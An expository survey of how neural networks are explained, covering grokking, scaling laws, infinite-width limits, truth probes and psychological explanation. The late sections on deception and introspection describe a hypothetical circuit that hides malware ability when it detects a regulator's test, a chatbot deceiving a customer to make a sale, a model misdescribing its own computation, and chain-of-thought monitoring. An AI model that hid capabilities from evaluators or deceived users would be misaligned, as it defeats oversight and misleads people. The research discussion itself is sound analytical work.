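The path a network takes through training sometimes matters a great deal. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could get every training example right but fail on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeed on those too. They called this grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment on addition modulo 113, accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

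Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm they had found in the finished network to look behind these curves. They defined two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed:

- The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies of the final algorithm remain in its scores. It is low if the algorithm works on its own.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. It is low if the network has memorised the answers and can do without the algorithm.

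| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general algorithm thus forms gradually, while the accuracy curves barely move. The jump comes later, when the network loses its memorised answers.

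Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorised answers and the algorithm both get the training pairs right, but the algorithm does so with smaller weights. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or a similar penalty it did not happen. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

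Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory with new predictions. Memorising should require more weight for every extra example, while the algorithm needs the same weight however many examples there are. If memorising takes 1 unit of weight per example and the algorithm takes 1,000 units in total, the algorithm needs less weight only above 1,000 examples. A network that has grokked should therefore go back to memorising if its training continues on a small enough dataset (ungrokking), and a network trained on a dataset near the threshold size should generalise only partly (semi-grokking). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that experiments confirmed both predictions.

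The details vary between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* followed two-layer networks that learned to add modulo 23 from three quarters of the pairs. The waves in these networks were already growing during memorisation. The loss on new pairs first dropped sharply while the weights were still getting larger, whereas in the networks of Nanda and colleagues the weights were shrinking by then. The two-layer networks first learned the pairs that occur in both orders in the training data, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and for a while got every other training pair wrong.

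Researchers also disagree about whether grokking needs an explicit penalty. Vimal Thilak and colleagues argue that a recurring instability in the optimiser, the "slingshot", can have the same effect. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, repeated the modulo-113 experiment with weight decay and saw sharp spikes at around steps 22,000 and 42,000 that look like slingshots. Both causes may therefore act in the same run.

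### Whether the history explains the mechanism or only dates it

Nanda and colleagues had to know the five final frequencies before they could calculate either of their measures. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive progress measures this way, from the finished mechanism, and then apply them to earlier stages. The resulting curves show when the algorithm formed, but not why the network came to use circles.

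Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, therefore start from the training data. If one of the two numbers goes up by 1, the right answer moves one place round the circle. Waves are the patterns that keep their form under every such shift, and so, when the starting weights are small, each frequency grows or fades almost independently of the rest. In a two-layer network, each unit has one set of weights for each input number and one for the answer. In the simplest case, where a wave has the same strength s in all three sets and their peaks line up, the equations reduce to

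ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where λ is the weight decay and C is a constant. A wave grows if s is above λ/C and fades if it is below. Growth also favours whichever wave is ahead. With C = 1 and no weight decay, two waves that start at 0.2 and 0.1 reach 1 and 0.17 by time 4, so a lead of two to one has become six to one. This is why a unit typically ends up with a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls the process a lottery, in which the winner is the wave that starts out strong and well aligned.

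Wang, Yao and colleagues also trained networks on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, varying only the weight decay. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training data, including the wrong labels, and got no new pairs right. At 0.0001 it learned to add but kept the wrong labels. At 0.0005 it added correctly and no longer reproduced them, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

Results like these explain part of the mechanism, not only when it formed. The structure of addition explains why the network uses waves, the random starting weights explain why it uses particular frequencies, and weight decay explains why it ends up with the algorithm rather than memorised answers. Even if researchers know that the starting weights favoured frequency 14, they still have to examine the finished network to learn how it combines two waves into an answer. The derivation also applies only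 to small starting weights and a very simple network, and nobody has one for the circuit that chooses between Mary and John.

Researchers can also discover that an explanation of a trained network is bad by testing it on earlier versions of the network, as happened with the alignment maps that fitted Pythia models before any training.

### Developmental interpretability

Researchers in developmental interpretability study how structure forms during training, often without knowing the final mechanism. Their main measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Roughly, it describes how fast the range of nearby weights with loss within ε of the solution's shrinks as ε decreases. For a single weight with loss w², the weights with loss below ε span an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), and the coefficient is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the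 width is 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. A solution with a lower coefficient depends less on exact weights and is simpler in that sense.

In 2024, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a small language model. They used it to divide training into stages, which matched changes in what the model could do, from predicting common pairs of words to forming induction heads. The theory also predicts that an ideal statistical learner will move from simple, less accurate solutions to more complex, accurate ones as it gets more data. Gradient descent often follows the same order in toy networks, though grokking ends with a move to a simpler solution.

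Predicting the moment of a change is harder. Nanda and colleagues said in 2023 that they had no way to predict when grokking would happen. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a quantity, calculated during training, that separates runs that will grok from runs that won't. It does this 100 to 200 epochs in advance. The quantity also passes through 1 at about the time of grokking, for arithmetic modulo 59 and modulo 47. But the crossing appears only when the researchers line up the runs by when each one grokked, which nobody knows beforehand.

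### Freeborn's hypothesis that patchwork is the default

A network that has grokked addition is unusually tidy. Freeborn, a philosopher, proposes that networks do learn real regularities, but usually through many pieces that each work for some inputs rather than through one principle that covers them all. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn traces this to training. Patchwork solutions are plentiful, as the experiments with random labels show. Training in small steps tends to reach them early, because getting one group of inputs right is easier than learning one rule that covers every group. They also last, because a loss near zero provides little pressure to reorganise the network. A unified solution therefore generally needs some pressure towards compression, such as weight decay, and a subject with a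 simple regularity that the network can represent. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that how the inputs are encoded also matters.

The best evidence comes from arithmetic. Small networks trained only on modular addition, with weight decay, develop a single algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models, for which arithmetic is a small part of the training text, instead use a "bag of heuristics". For example, some units respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

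Freeborn also trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. The first predicted the planet's position in the sky directly from the date, and reproduced the observations but contained nothing like an orbit. The second could adjust only the properties of an ellipse around the sun. Training it gave an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Because Freeborn had built the ellipse in, this shows that restricting the possible solutions can produce a unified one, but it doesn't show that a network would reach one without that restriction.

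These cases show that patchwork occurs, but not that it is the default. Wilson takes the same random-label experiments as a reason to look for a preference for simplicity that networks have without special pressure. The two views are partly compatible, because a bag of heuristics can be much shorter than a list of memorised sums and still much longer than the rule for addition. A lack of weight decay can't be the whole explanation for patchwork in language models, since developers commonly use it to train them too. Freeborn's explanation is that nothing in their training pushes them to compress arithmetic in particular, which is plausible but hard to measure. Language models aren't pure patchwork either, since Llama 3.1 8B reuses the same units for plain sums and for calculations with months and hours.

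If Freeborn is right, a dispute about unification has no general answer, because how much an explanation can unify depends on the network. Yunus Prasetya objected to Erasmus and colleagues that networks are not explainable on Kitcher's account, because each one needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that an explanation which unifies little is still an explanation. Freeborn thinks a network's training gives some indication of how much unification to expect. It makes sense to look for a single algorithm where the task has a simple rule and training favoured compression. In other cases, a correct explanation may be a list of heuristics and the inputs to which each applies. Freeborn doesn't expect size alone to change this, because "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork". If a model does arithmetic with such heuristics, anyone who explains it by the schoolbook rule for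 carrying will wrongly predict correct answers to sums that none of the heuristics covers.

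## Explaining networks by general laws, limiting cases and overall structure

A network can behave regularly as a whole even if its internal mechanisms are a patchwork, just as a gas does even though its molecules move chaotically. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without tracking individual molecules. Some researchers want similar explanations of networks, based on a law, an idealised limit or a property of the whole structure rather than on working parts.

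### Learning mechanics

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon and thirteen colleagues. They argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Just as physical mechanics studies how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would study how gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights. It would mostly predict averages over many weights and examples. They see the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, since researchers know the equation for every training step but can rarely solve it.

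They offer five kinds of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. In a linear network, which has no ReLU or similar function between its layers, training can split into separate equations, one for each independent pattern in the data. With two layers and suitable starting weights, the equation is

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where s is the strength of the pattern in the data and u is its strength in the network so far. If u starts at 0.01, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at time 0.95, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 2.3. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first.

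Other calculations become possible for infinitely wide networks. They showed that the scale of a network's output at the start of training can determine whether the network learns new features.

Simple laws also describe some measurements of ordinary networks, such as sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. When each step of gradient descent uses the whole training set, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. A loss of ½hw², with curvature h, shows why 2/η matters. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If η = 0.1 and h = 25, the factor is −1.5, so w overshoots zero by more every time. This happens whenever h is above 2/η, which is 20 in this example. In real networks, the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

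Theory has also made some training settings easier to choose. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, but it stays nearly constant under a particular rule for rescaling the network, so engineers can find a good value on a small network and use it for a large one. Finally, different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

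Jamie Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. Learning mechanics could establish when the assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features have directions. Interpretability researchers in turn find phenomena for learning mechanics to explain, such as the waves in networks that add. But Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. For example, it might predict how often the wolf classifier errs on similar photos without identifying the role of snow.

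Many researchers doubt that such a theory is possible, because decades of work haven't produced one and the networks that theorists understand best are far simpler than a language model. The team answers that deep learning's success is recent, that theorists can now test ideas quickly, and that other sciences also took decades. The team expects theories of small pieces to be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. The learning-rate rule supports this, although a collection of such rules may never explain what a model can do.

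Others say that only high-level behaviour matters, or that what we need is a theory of data. The team replies that researchers should study every level, and should study data and training together. A last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. The team thinks human experts will probably stay involved, and adds that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The second reason is stronger because it holds whether people or AI discover the theory.

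### Scaling laws

The best candidates for laws of deep learning are scaling laws, which relate a network's loss on new data to its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of data. For language models, D is a number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

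*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits this formula to language models trained on Wikipedia. One selection of training runs gave E = 0.758, A = 4,905, α = 0.421, B = 482,000 and β = 0.713. For ten million weights and 100 million tokens, these values predict a loss of 0.76 + 5.54 + 0.95 = 7.25. Another selection gave E = 0, A = 3,428, α = 0.399, B = 2,366 and β = 0.392, which predict the same loss. Each version accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to. Yet for a billion weights and ten billion tokens, the first predicts a loss of 1.59 and the second 1.16. A close fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the exponents are right or that predictions for much larger models will be good.

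Miscounting every model's weights by the same factor does less harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this error changes the coefficient A but leaves the exponent α about the same.

The exponents also differ between subjects. For Chinchilla, a set of language models, β was 0.28, so it takes about 12 times as much data to halve the last term of the formula. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same formula to networks for particle physics and found a β of about 0.06, so halving the term takes about 100,000 times as much data.

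If the formula is a law, deducing a network's loss from it satisfies the covering-law account of explanation. But the flagpole problem applies here too. Someone who knows the loss and the number of weights can deduce the amount of data just as easily, even though the loss doesn't explain how much data people collected.

Experiments show that the amount of data affects the loss and not the reverse, which the formula alone doesn't show. If researchers retrain the network on more data, the loss falls, whereas damaging a network to raise its loss doesn't change how much data it was trained on. On Woodward's account, the law can therefore explain why one network has a lower loss than another that had less data. But it doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law or why the exponent is 0.28 and not 0.5. Zhao similarly argues that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete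 causal mechanism. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the laws' importance to their accuracy over many orders of magnitude, which is a reason to trust them as predictions. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the formula above often fits much worse than other methods.

### Where the exponents come from

Kepler's laws described the planets' orbits long before Newton derived them from gravity. Theorists are similarly trying to derive scaling laws from something more basic. Many assume that the frequencies of the skills or facts to be learned follow a power law, and that networks learn the common ones first. The loss then follows a power law too. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) objects that this doesn't explain why such different kinds of data would all have that structure.

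Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, work out the exponent for the amount of data in four steps, starting with two properties that they can measure in a body of text:

1. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−δ).
2. More context makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens approaches its minimum roughly as n^(−γ).
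3. In a training set of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about P^(−1/2). A model can use context only up to the distance where the real correlations are this weak, which is about P^(1/(2δ)) tokens.
4. The avoidable part of the loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, so it falls as P^(−γ/(2δ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and δ is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and reduce the avoidable loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When the team trained small language models on each collection, the losses fell at about the predicted rates, although nobody had adjusted the predictions to fit them.

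The team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to count. But models of quite different designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. Their tests cover distances of only a few tens of tokens.

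Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, think the exponents hardly depend on the training text. Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the predictions become confident, this function shrinks the gradients, and one part of the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. Another part comes from interference between overlapping features and falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. A third part falls in inverse proportion to its depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. If width and depth grow together, the number of weights, N, grows as the cube of the width, so both of these parts fall as N^(−1/3). On this theory the data affect only the coefficients, such as A and B. When Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time instead of fixing it, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia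 models.

An exponent of one third is well above 0.185 and 0.141. Liu and Gore suggest that the theories may describe different periods of training, with the text determining the exponent while predictions are still vague and softmax determining it later. One could test this by training large models on texts whose correlations fade at different rates. The exponent should change with the text under Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, but only the coefficients should change under Liu and Gore's. Whichever theory is right would make the scaling law a better explanation, because we would know what the exponent depends on.

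### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists often calculate as if a network had infinitely many units, though no real network does. In the best-known version, they multiply each unit's contribution to the output by 1/√n, where n is the number of units in a layer, and let n grow without limit.

The individual weights then hardly need to change. With 10,000 units, each contribution counts for 1/100. If training changes each of them by 0.01 in a helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. As n grows, the changes shrink towards zero, and a straight-line approximation to the network becomes exact:

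f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights and ∇f is the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Training such a network with a squared-error loss is a form of linear regression, which theorists can solve. They can calculate how the outputs change during training and how large the error on new data will be. The key quantity, the neural tangent kernel, is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

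It measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x.

Feature learning disappears in this "lazy" limit. The activations inside the network barely change during training, which only finds a new way to combine them. Training the wolf classifier likewise only reweighted activations that Inception already supplied. The lazy limit therefore can't explain how Inception came to have curve detectors. It also tends to overestimate how much data networks need.

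Networks still learn features in a different limit, where each unit's contribution is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 10,000 units, each contribution then has to change by 1 to change the output by 1, so the weights move substantially. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed the same contrast in a finite network of 200 units that learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the units' weights grew and lined up with those of the three units, but when they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

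### How a false assumption can explain

Both limits assume something false about every real network. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a highly simplified model can explain a real system even if it doesn't represent it accurately, provided there is an account of why the differences between the two don't matter. For wide networks, part of this account is that, with enough units, the peculiarities of each one average out and only the distribution of the units' weights matters.

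Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice can't account for the direction of such explanations. If the infinite network and the real one behave alike because their differences are irrelevant, it is unclear why the first should explain the second and not the reverse. Lange also suspects that their account depends on features that model and system share after all. This seems right for networks. The infinite one is informative because real ones also average over many units. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the physicists' method Batterman and Rice use can't by itself show that details are irrelevant.

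Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, later argued that one often can't separate a model's false assumptions from the rest of it. The lazy limit illustrates this, because the assumption that makes its equations solvable also removes feature learning. Whether that matters depends on what is being explained. The limit can explain why a very wide network reaches a low training loss, which happens with or without new features, but not why the network has the features it has.

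Jamie Simon and colleagues describe a belief that many theorists share, the Discretization Hypothesis, that finite networks approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. If so, being finite should save resources but generally make performance worse. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would disprove the hypothesis.

### Topological explanation

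A network's shape and connectivity can also explain its properties. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies an account by the philosopher Daniel Kostić. On this account, a topological property F explains an empirical property G of a system if the system has both, if G would have been different had F been different, and if F answers the question of why the system has G.

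Rabiza's clearest case comes from Chris Olah. Points on a line belong to class A if they lie between −1/3 and 1/3, and to class B if they lie between −1 and −2/3 or between 2/3 and 1. A hidden unit whose activation always rises with its input keeps the points in order, so class A stays between the two halves of class B and no single threshold can separate them. A network with one such unit per layer therefore cannot separate the classes, however deep it is. With two units, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, so a point belongs to class A when only the first is on.

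This explanation is a mathematical proof, so it needs no experiment. But it depends on the kind of unit, since a single unit that computed the absolute value would fold the line in half and separate the classes.

The evidence in Rabiza's other cases varies a great deal:

| Property cited | What it is supposed to explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Links between a person and friends who play ball games, in a network that reads social graphs | The prediction that this person will play basketball | Later methods delete links and check whether such predictions change |
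| Edge detectors in the first layer that form a circle, covering every angle | Better accuracy on new kinds of images | Building the circle in raised accuracy; nobody removed a learned one |
| A mixture of long and short paths through the network | Accuracy on handwritten digits | A correlation across 10,000 random architectures |
| Long-lasting holes in the pattern of correlations between units | A small gap between training and test accuracy | A correlation that predicts test accuracy to within about 5 to 8 percentage points |

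A correlation isn't enough to explain something, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Rabiza therefore calls most of these cases candidate explanations. Even the circle experiment leaves some doubt, since the improvement might come from having good edge detectors rather than from the circle they form.

Some mechanists regard topological explanations as really mechanistic, while other philosophers consider them a separate kind. Rabiza, a pluralist, holds that an explanation can rest on topology even when it also mentions causes. Olah's case supports this, because tracing the arithmetic of one failed network would show how that network failed, but not that every network of that shape must fail. The case of the long and short paths depends more on mechanistic explanation, because the main reason to believe that the mixture helps is an account of what the parts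 do: short paths carry signals and gradients easily, while long ones allow more processing.

### Whether different networks converge

If networks with different architectures and training data come to represent things in the same way, those differences don't matter to the result, and one explanation could cover many networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They found that as language models improved, their representations became more similar to those of image models.

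One way to measure this is to give captions to a language model and the matching pictures to an image model. For each item, researchers list its ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations. If three items are on both lists, the overlap is 30%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores that arise by chance when the items are shuffled. After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. There was still agreement about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that networks come to share relations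 between items more than exact distances.

The correction is itself disputed. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of correction for this maximum can by itself make the global convergence disappear, so they consider the question open.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that a similarity score doesn't establish what the activations represent, so the agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks, which is close to what Harding requires. Even real agreement might reflect the data rather than reality, because people photograph and write about the same things.

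It would still be useful to know that networks have the same neighbours. Someone who found that one network represents huskies and wolves as similar could expect the same of another, though not the same directions or distances. The steps from representations to an answer could still differ. GPT-2 and Pythia models seem to use different steps to choose between Mary and John, and two networks could do so even if they represented the same names as similar.

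## Explaining behaviour by beliefs, goals and the model's own account

General laws cover many networks at once, but someone who uses a language model usually wants to know why it gave one particular answer. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and goals, and the same kind of explanation seems to fit here. A spectator may say that a chess program moved its queen to f8 because it wanted to win and believed that this move would do it. The spectator can give this explanation without knowing anything about units, weights or training data.

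Daniel Dennett called explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals the intentional stance. We assume the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Nobody could predict a strong chess program's next move by following its circuits by hand, but a good player who assumes it wants to win can often guess the move. For Dennett, a system that we can predict this way reliably and across many situations has beliefs, and it doesn't need any particular kind of internal state to have them.

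Behaviour often fits more than one set of beliefs and goals. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a record player is in stock when it isn't. The chatbot may have the wrong information, or it may have the right information and a goal of making a sale. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts philosophers who interpret people from their behaviour, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, with David Lewis, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. For a network, the equivalent facts are its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

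Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also look for beliefs inside the network, although they accept that many accounts of belief don't require this. They point out that the usual tests of what people believe don't work on language models. For example, we can ask a person to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model can't receive the dollar. They also thought models showed too little behaviour to interpret. That reason for looking inside has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents, but researchers still have far better access to a model's insides than to a person's.

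### Propositional interpretability

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, or attitudes to a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers calls the project of explaining AI systems in these terms propositional interpretability. It requires more than a list of active features. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

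Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system would take a full description of a network and list the network's attitudes as they change. A log for the chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win with a probability of 0.8, the goal of making that move, and then the move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One remedy is to record only the active attitudes.

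Present methods do parts of this job. Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations that mattered when a model recalled that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then altered the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". The evidence is better for the network trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed its activations so that a probe read a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece, so it uses this information about the board.

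Probes only find what researchers look for, and to train them researchers need to know whether each proposition is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues got around part of this problem by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe for which name goes with which country, which together can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose what to look for in advance, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Goals are even harder to identify because, although researchers can label thousands of sentences as true or false, nobody has a comparable set of examples labelled with a model's real goals.

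Some philosophers object that only things with minds have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by widening the notion, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. This makes psychological explanations perhaps too easy to obtain, since the thermostat's switch already explains what it does. Such explanations are more useful where the mechanism is hard to follow. Patricia and Paul Churchland think belief and desire are crude categories even for people. Chalmers agrees that AI may need better categories, but expects them to resemble goals and models of the world.

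Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. The word "water" would refer to that liquid when speakers there used it, even if they were just like us inside. If the same holds for networks, a complete record of a network's computation isn't enough to determine what it believes. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which lose little for most purposes.

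### Testing a probe for truth

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a representation that plays the role of belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers read from the representation is mostly true.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically. If "Paris is in France" gets a probability of 0.9, "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.1, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
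- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way that a belief would guide it.

They apply these to an experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who gave language models statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". A probe then classified each statement as true or false using only some of the model's activations. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts. Azaria and Mitchell described this as extracting the model's belief.

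Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on the common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time on an even mix of true and false statements. Including some other negated sentences in the probes' training did not improve their accuracy.

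The probes therefore met the accuracy standard only on the original kind of statement, and they failed the coherence standard. They also give little reason to expect uniformity, which matters most for subjects where nobody knows the answer. They don't show that the model uses what they detect either, because a probe only reads activations.

The probes could instead have detected any property that correlated with truth in those data, such as being easy to verify online. Testing for coherence alone doesn't solve this problem. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a representation that treats a statement and its negation consistently, but a representation of "most Westerners believe this" would pass that test nearly as well as one of "this is true".

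Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to truth. They asked a model whether statements were true and changed its activations along that direction, which gave some evidence that the model uses it. But the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts somewhat against both coherence and uniformity.

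Beliefs also affect much more than "true" or "false" answers. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple before going out in the rain. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should stop recommending the umbrella. Nobody yet has tests like this for a wide range of tasks.

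### Whether beliefs compete with mechanisms

One might say that Claude completed the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" because it believed that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph gives an algorithmic explanation of the same answer, in terms of features and the connections between them. Chalmers, a pluralist, thinks both explanations can be correct. He expects the algorithmic explanation to predict better in many cases, but the belief explanation gives a reason, is easier to follow and can cover models that work differently inside. Millière and Buckner likewise describe the brain's mechanisms at levels from molecules up to memory and reasoning.

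Psychological and mechanistic explanations can still conflict. If Claude answered "Austin" because it believed Dallas was in Texas, it would have answered differently had it believed Dallas was in California, and replacing its Texas features with California ones did change the answer. Had the replacement made no difference, the explanation by belief would have been wrong, even though it correctly predicts "Austin". So a discovery about the mechanism can refute a psychological explanation, even though such an explanation doesn't have to mention the mechanism. Dennett's followers can dispute this, because they judge the explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour, not by what happens when someone alters its activations.

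### Deception

The chatbot's false answer about the record player shows why the difference matters. Williams and colleagues report the standard philosophical definitions, on which deceiving means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying means telling someone something false that one doesn't believe. A footballer who feints deceives without lying, and an actor who speaks a false line does neither.

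The chatbot's false statement has three possible explanations, and each predicts a different result. If the chatbot made a mistake, correcting its information about the stock should correct the answer. If it was deceiving the customer, it already had the correct information, and removing its goal of making a sale should change the answer. If it was playing a shopkeeper in a story, ending the story should be enough. Testing for deception requires finding a goal inside the model, and current methods are weakest at this. Showing that the model knows the facts doesn't reveal its goal either, because accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

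One could instead call a chatbot deceptive whenever it keeps giving answers that users predictably misunderstand, regardless of its internal states. Williams and colleagues note that this definition would defeat the purpose of looking for deception in a model's internals, because that search assumes the internal states matter.

They also imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides the ability to write malware when it detects a regulator's test, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and directs them to emergency care. Their ethical point is that only the first clearly ought to be removed. But the example also shows a limit of mechanistic explanation. The description "this circuit suppresses information that the model has" may be true of all three, but it leaves out the purpose of the suppression,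 which most people would want to know.

### Asking the model

Explaining a model's behaviour would be much easier if the model could accurately describe its own computation. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the answer about Dallas, also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, Claude answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in textbooks but not the one the graph showed.

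Even an accurate answer may not come from introspection, because a model is trained on a lot of text about similar systems and can make a good guess. Felix Binder and colleagues therefore compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicts it. If the first model does better, it seems to have some access to itself that an observer lacks. Jack Lindsey later tested whether models could report on states he had inserted into their activations. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that his results establish only that a model can detect a change, not that it has direct access to what the inserted state is about, which it would need to identify to explain an answer.

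### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is a better candidate for an explanation than an account given afterwards, because it becomes part of the model's input and can help to cause the answer. It is also written in ordinary sentences, so at its best it would be a thought log that needs no decoding. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only the models' actions and outputs.

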